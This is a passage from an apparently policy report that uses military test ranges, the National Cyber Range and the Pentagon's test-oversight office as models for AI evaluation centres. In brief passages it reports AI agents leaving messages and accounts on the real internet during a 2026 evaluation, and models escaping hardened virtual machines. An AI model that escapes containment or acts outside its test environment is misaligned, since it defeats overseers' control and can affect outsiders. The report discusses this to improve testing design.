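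The Army, Navy and Air Force run most of the ranges themselves, while the Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center oversees the 23 most important sites and reviews their budgets. These sites have about $4 billion in funding, according to the National Academies' *Necessary DoD Range Capabilities to Ensure Operational Superiority of U.S. Defense Systems* (2021). Users pay the direct costs of their own tests. Congress pays for much of the overhead, which the sites can't legally charge to most users. This probably encourages testing, since a programme that had to pay the full cost might skip some tests.

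To get time on a range, a weapons programme writes its needs into a test plan early in development. The military services then decide what to pay for, based on what they expect to need in three to five years. These decisions are hard to change, so a programme that discovers a new need late may have no range that can meet it. When several programmes want the same facility, the Test Resource Management Center helps decide who goes first.

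A sudden rise in demand can cause long waits for test facilities, as it did for hypersonic weapons, which fly at least five times as fast as sound. *Hypersonic Weapons*, a March 2021 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, said that users had booked nearly every suitable wind tunnel a year or more ahead. Of the 26 facilities that could support hypersonic research, 14 dated from before 1970. The military wanted to run up to 40 flight tests in five years but relied mainly on one long-range flight corridor, which couldn't handle that many. A programme that couldn't get into the right tunnel had to wait or learn less, for instance by relying more on computer models.

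A year later, the DoD Inspector General (2022) looked at the Arnold complex in Tennessee, which has some of the most important of these tunnels. Arnold had no single record of the requests it turned down or the tests it delayed or cancelled, so it couldn't accurately predict demand or work out how much capacity it lacked. Its commander agreed to set up a proper tracking system. Some of Arnold's equipment was also so old that staff had to order custom-made spare parts, which could take six months to arrive.

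Officials at Arnold traced the shortage to the early 2000s, when demand for hypersonic tests was low. Arnold therefore couldn't justify spending money to maintain or improve its facilities, and they were in poor condition when demand returned. Much of the Inspector General's report is redacted, but DiMascio (2023), in *The Week In Defense, May 10-18, 2023*, similarly links the unreliable equipment to underfunding before the Pentagon renewed its interest in hypersonic weapons.

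Other reviews suggest that the problem extends well beyond hypersonics. The National Academies found that many ranges date from the 1950s and that the needs of current programmes drive most investment, which leaves little incentive to prepare for weapons 10 or 15 years away. At Point Mugu, a naval base in California, nearly a third of the budget for improvements went on maintaining what was already there. A Pentagon review in June 2026 found that military laboratories were more than 45 years old on average. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review asks Congress to fence off $5B over 5 years* (2026) reports that the services kept diverting their building money to more urgent needs such as barracks. The reviewers wanted a separate fund of nearly $5 billion that the services could not divert.

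Forty separate sets of wind tunnels would have cost far more and would probably have decayed too, so none of this shows that sharing was a mistake. The lesson for AI is that a shared centre needs money for capacity before demand arrives, and AI testers have much less than 15 years to prepare. An AI centre could also avoid Arnold's blind spot at little cost by recording every request it refuses or delays. Publishing the numbers would let Congress see the queue growing before the wait reached two and a half months.

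### The National Cyber Range

The National Cyber Range is the military site most like an AI test centre. The armed forces use it to test software and practise hacking on simulated networks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed it between 2009 and 2012. Seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and Johns Hopkins, took part in the first phase, according to Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures* (2010). They spent about six months producing designs and demonstration plans. In October 2012, the Test Resource Management Center took over the range, which was at a Lockheed Martin site in Orlando.

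Christensen (2015), in *The National Cyber Range*, describes how it worked when he was its director. Each test went through roughly the same steps:

1. The user and the range's staff write a specification of the network they need.
2. Software picks computers for it from a common pool.
3. The software wires the computers together automatically, then installs the programs for the test.
4. The users run their test and collect data.
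5. The software wipes every machine back to a known clean state and returns it to the pool.

Christensen said this automation had cut timelines from weeks or months to hours or days. He was promoting the range to potential users, but his explanation is plausible because people no longer had to rewire and clean each network by hand.

The range could run four tests at once at different levels of secrecy. It kept their networks apart so that malicious software or data from one test couldn't spill into another, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber warfare test and measurement at National Test Range* explains. One test could include up to 40,000 simulated machines. These could represent parts of the public internet, with working web and email servers, according to the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range*.

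This might have helped with UK AISI's problem in July 2026, when agents left messages and accounts on the real internet and later agents used them. On a range with its own imitation internet, testers could have wiped them between runs, and no outsider would have received a message. But the range's designers worried mainly about malicious software and human attackers. OpenAI's models have since found ways out of hardened virtual machines, so AI testers can't assume that an older design would contain them.

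Users contacted the range to arrange a test and agreed on the details in a series of technical meetings. The director reviewed the schedule every month and could add or move tests. The government paid to run the range, while users paid only for their own staff, travel and equipment. Users owned the data, and the range released it only if they agreed. This rule may be sensible when a military office wants to find and fix its own weaknesses, but if an AI centre adopted it, a developer could withhold any bad result.

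Demand soon became a problem for the military's cyber ranges too. At one point, training needs nearly used up the spending limit on Lockheed Martin's contract, according to Defense Daily's *Amid Heavy Operational Tempo, Lockheed Martin Awarded Extension For National Cyber Range*. OODA Loop's *National Cyber Ranges* describes a later period when five sites were overwhelmed and the military was paying for three more.

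The single range has become the National Cyber Range Complex, a network of sites that the Test Resource Management Center still runs. Four of them have their own specialities, as Southern Maryland News Net's *Navy Unveils New National Cyber Range to Bolster Defense Cybersecurity* reports:

| Site | Main focus |
|---|---|
| Patuxent River, Maryland | Aircraft and their subsystems |
| Eglin, Florida | Air Force systems |
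| Charleston, South Carolina | Ships and submarines |
| Orlando, Florida | Training for military operations |

The sites share a core design and a set of tools, and a secure network lets them run a single test together. This is fairly close to federated testing, except that all the sites belong to one military. The change supports the idea that a central body can develop the tools first and add sites as demand grows. It is weaker evidence that a network of independent testers would work, because the Pentagon can order its own sites to use the same tools.

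The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) lists about $19.7 million to sustain the cyber range, a small shared facility, in the 2016 fiscal year. That is roughly twice what CAISSI now gets for all of its work.

### The office that checks the testers

A weapon goes through two main kinds of test before the military buys it in large numbers. In developmental testing, contractors and the government look for design problems early enough to fix them. In operational testing, the government checks whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) also describes live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do.

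The military services run operational tests through their own test organisations. Because they also want the weapons, they have some reason to test them leniently. A separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), therefore oversees the tests. By law, it must approve the operational test plans for major weapons programmes, and it assesses whether the testing was adequate. It can do this without its own wind tunnels or missile ranges. An AI regulator could work similarly, with developers and outside evaluators running the tests and a small expert office approving the plans and checking the results.

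Managers of weapons programmes often blame testing for delays. GAO thinks this is usually unfair, because many programmes start with unrealistic plans and the tests only reveal the problems. An AI developer whose model fails a safety test a week before launch might also blame the tester. Testing earlier would often be quicker overall, because the developer would have more time to fix the problem.

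In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, which he expected to save $300 million a year. He wrote in the order that some of the office's work was "redundant" and that the office made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

The order cut the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, although it was back up to 45 by September 2025. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some of that fall came from programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, often outside their expertise, and that the office was short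 of specialists in electronic warfare.

Losing contractors also hurt DOT&E. It relied on a contractor to store its test data, and GAO (2026) found that staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. An AI overseer should keep its own copies of test records so that it still has them if a contract is cancelled or a dispute with a developer arises.

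GAO didn't identify any weapon that reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts, but it warned that this was now more likely. Hegseth's argument about speed may be right in some cases, because not every programme needs the same scrutiny. But any harm from the cuts is harder to measure than the saving, because a missed fault may not be discovered until a war.

The law doesn't clearly require DOT&E to oversee some of the fastest-moving programmes. In February 2026, it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a faster track called the middle tier of acquisition. Its staff feared the military services would use this track to avoid tests the law requires of other programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) therefore raises the question of whether Congress should define the office's duties towards these programmes. A law on AI testing could have a similar gap if it covered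 only public launches of new models. Developers could avoid a test by calling a model a preview or an update, or by using it only inside the company.

DOT&E is also part of the department whose weapons it judges, so the Secretary could cut its staff without abolishing it. A legal duty to check tests gives an office limited protection if someone else controls its staffing. CAISI's troubles with the Commerce Department and the White House suggest that an AI test office would face similar pressure.

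### A range that can be copied

AI testers have a large advantage over missile testers because they can copy a simulated network with little more than spare computers, while a second wind tunnel takes years to build. Ten approved testers could run copies of the same range on the same afternoon instead of waiting their turn.

Copying doesn't remove the other causes of delay. Testers still need access to the model, enough computing power, and people who can tell a real attack from a lucky guess. But even a partial improvement can shorten a queue a lot. If each evaluation at the centre with 3.6 requests a month takes five working days, two for running the model and three for human work, the centre can finish four a month. If extra copies let the machines run while staff did other work, it could finish about 6.7 a month, and the average time to a result would fall from two and a half months to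 about ten days.

Some shared test sites already let users do most of the work. For example, the US Energy Department worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to build a testbed called Mjölnir. Electricity companies and other users can upload an AI model, attack it in standard ways and compare its weaknesses with those of other models, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. This suits a company choosing between models it already has, but is much less suitable for an unreleased frontier model, because the developer would have to upload the weights.

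A simulation can also be wrong. *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a dogfighting AI that easily beat a human pilot in a DARPA digital simulation. When the agency put the AI in a real aircraft with a safety pilot, it no longer performed the same way. Running many copies of that simulation would have produced the same misleading result.

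The gap is probably smaller for hacking tests, because a simulated network can run the same software as a real one. But it lacks the employees who might notice an intruder, and The Last Ones is deliberately vulnerable. Testers could use cheap copies for most runs and save some money for a few slower, more realistic tests, as weapons programmes use computer models and wind tunnels before they fly a missile.

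Any copy of a secret test could leak, so testers would do better to copy only the empty range, without the planted flaws and answer keys. The sites of the National Cyber Range Complex similarly share tools without having to share each user's data.
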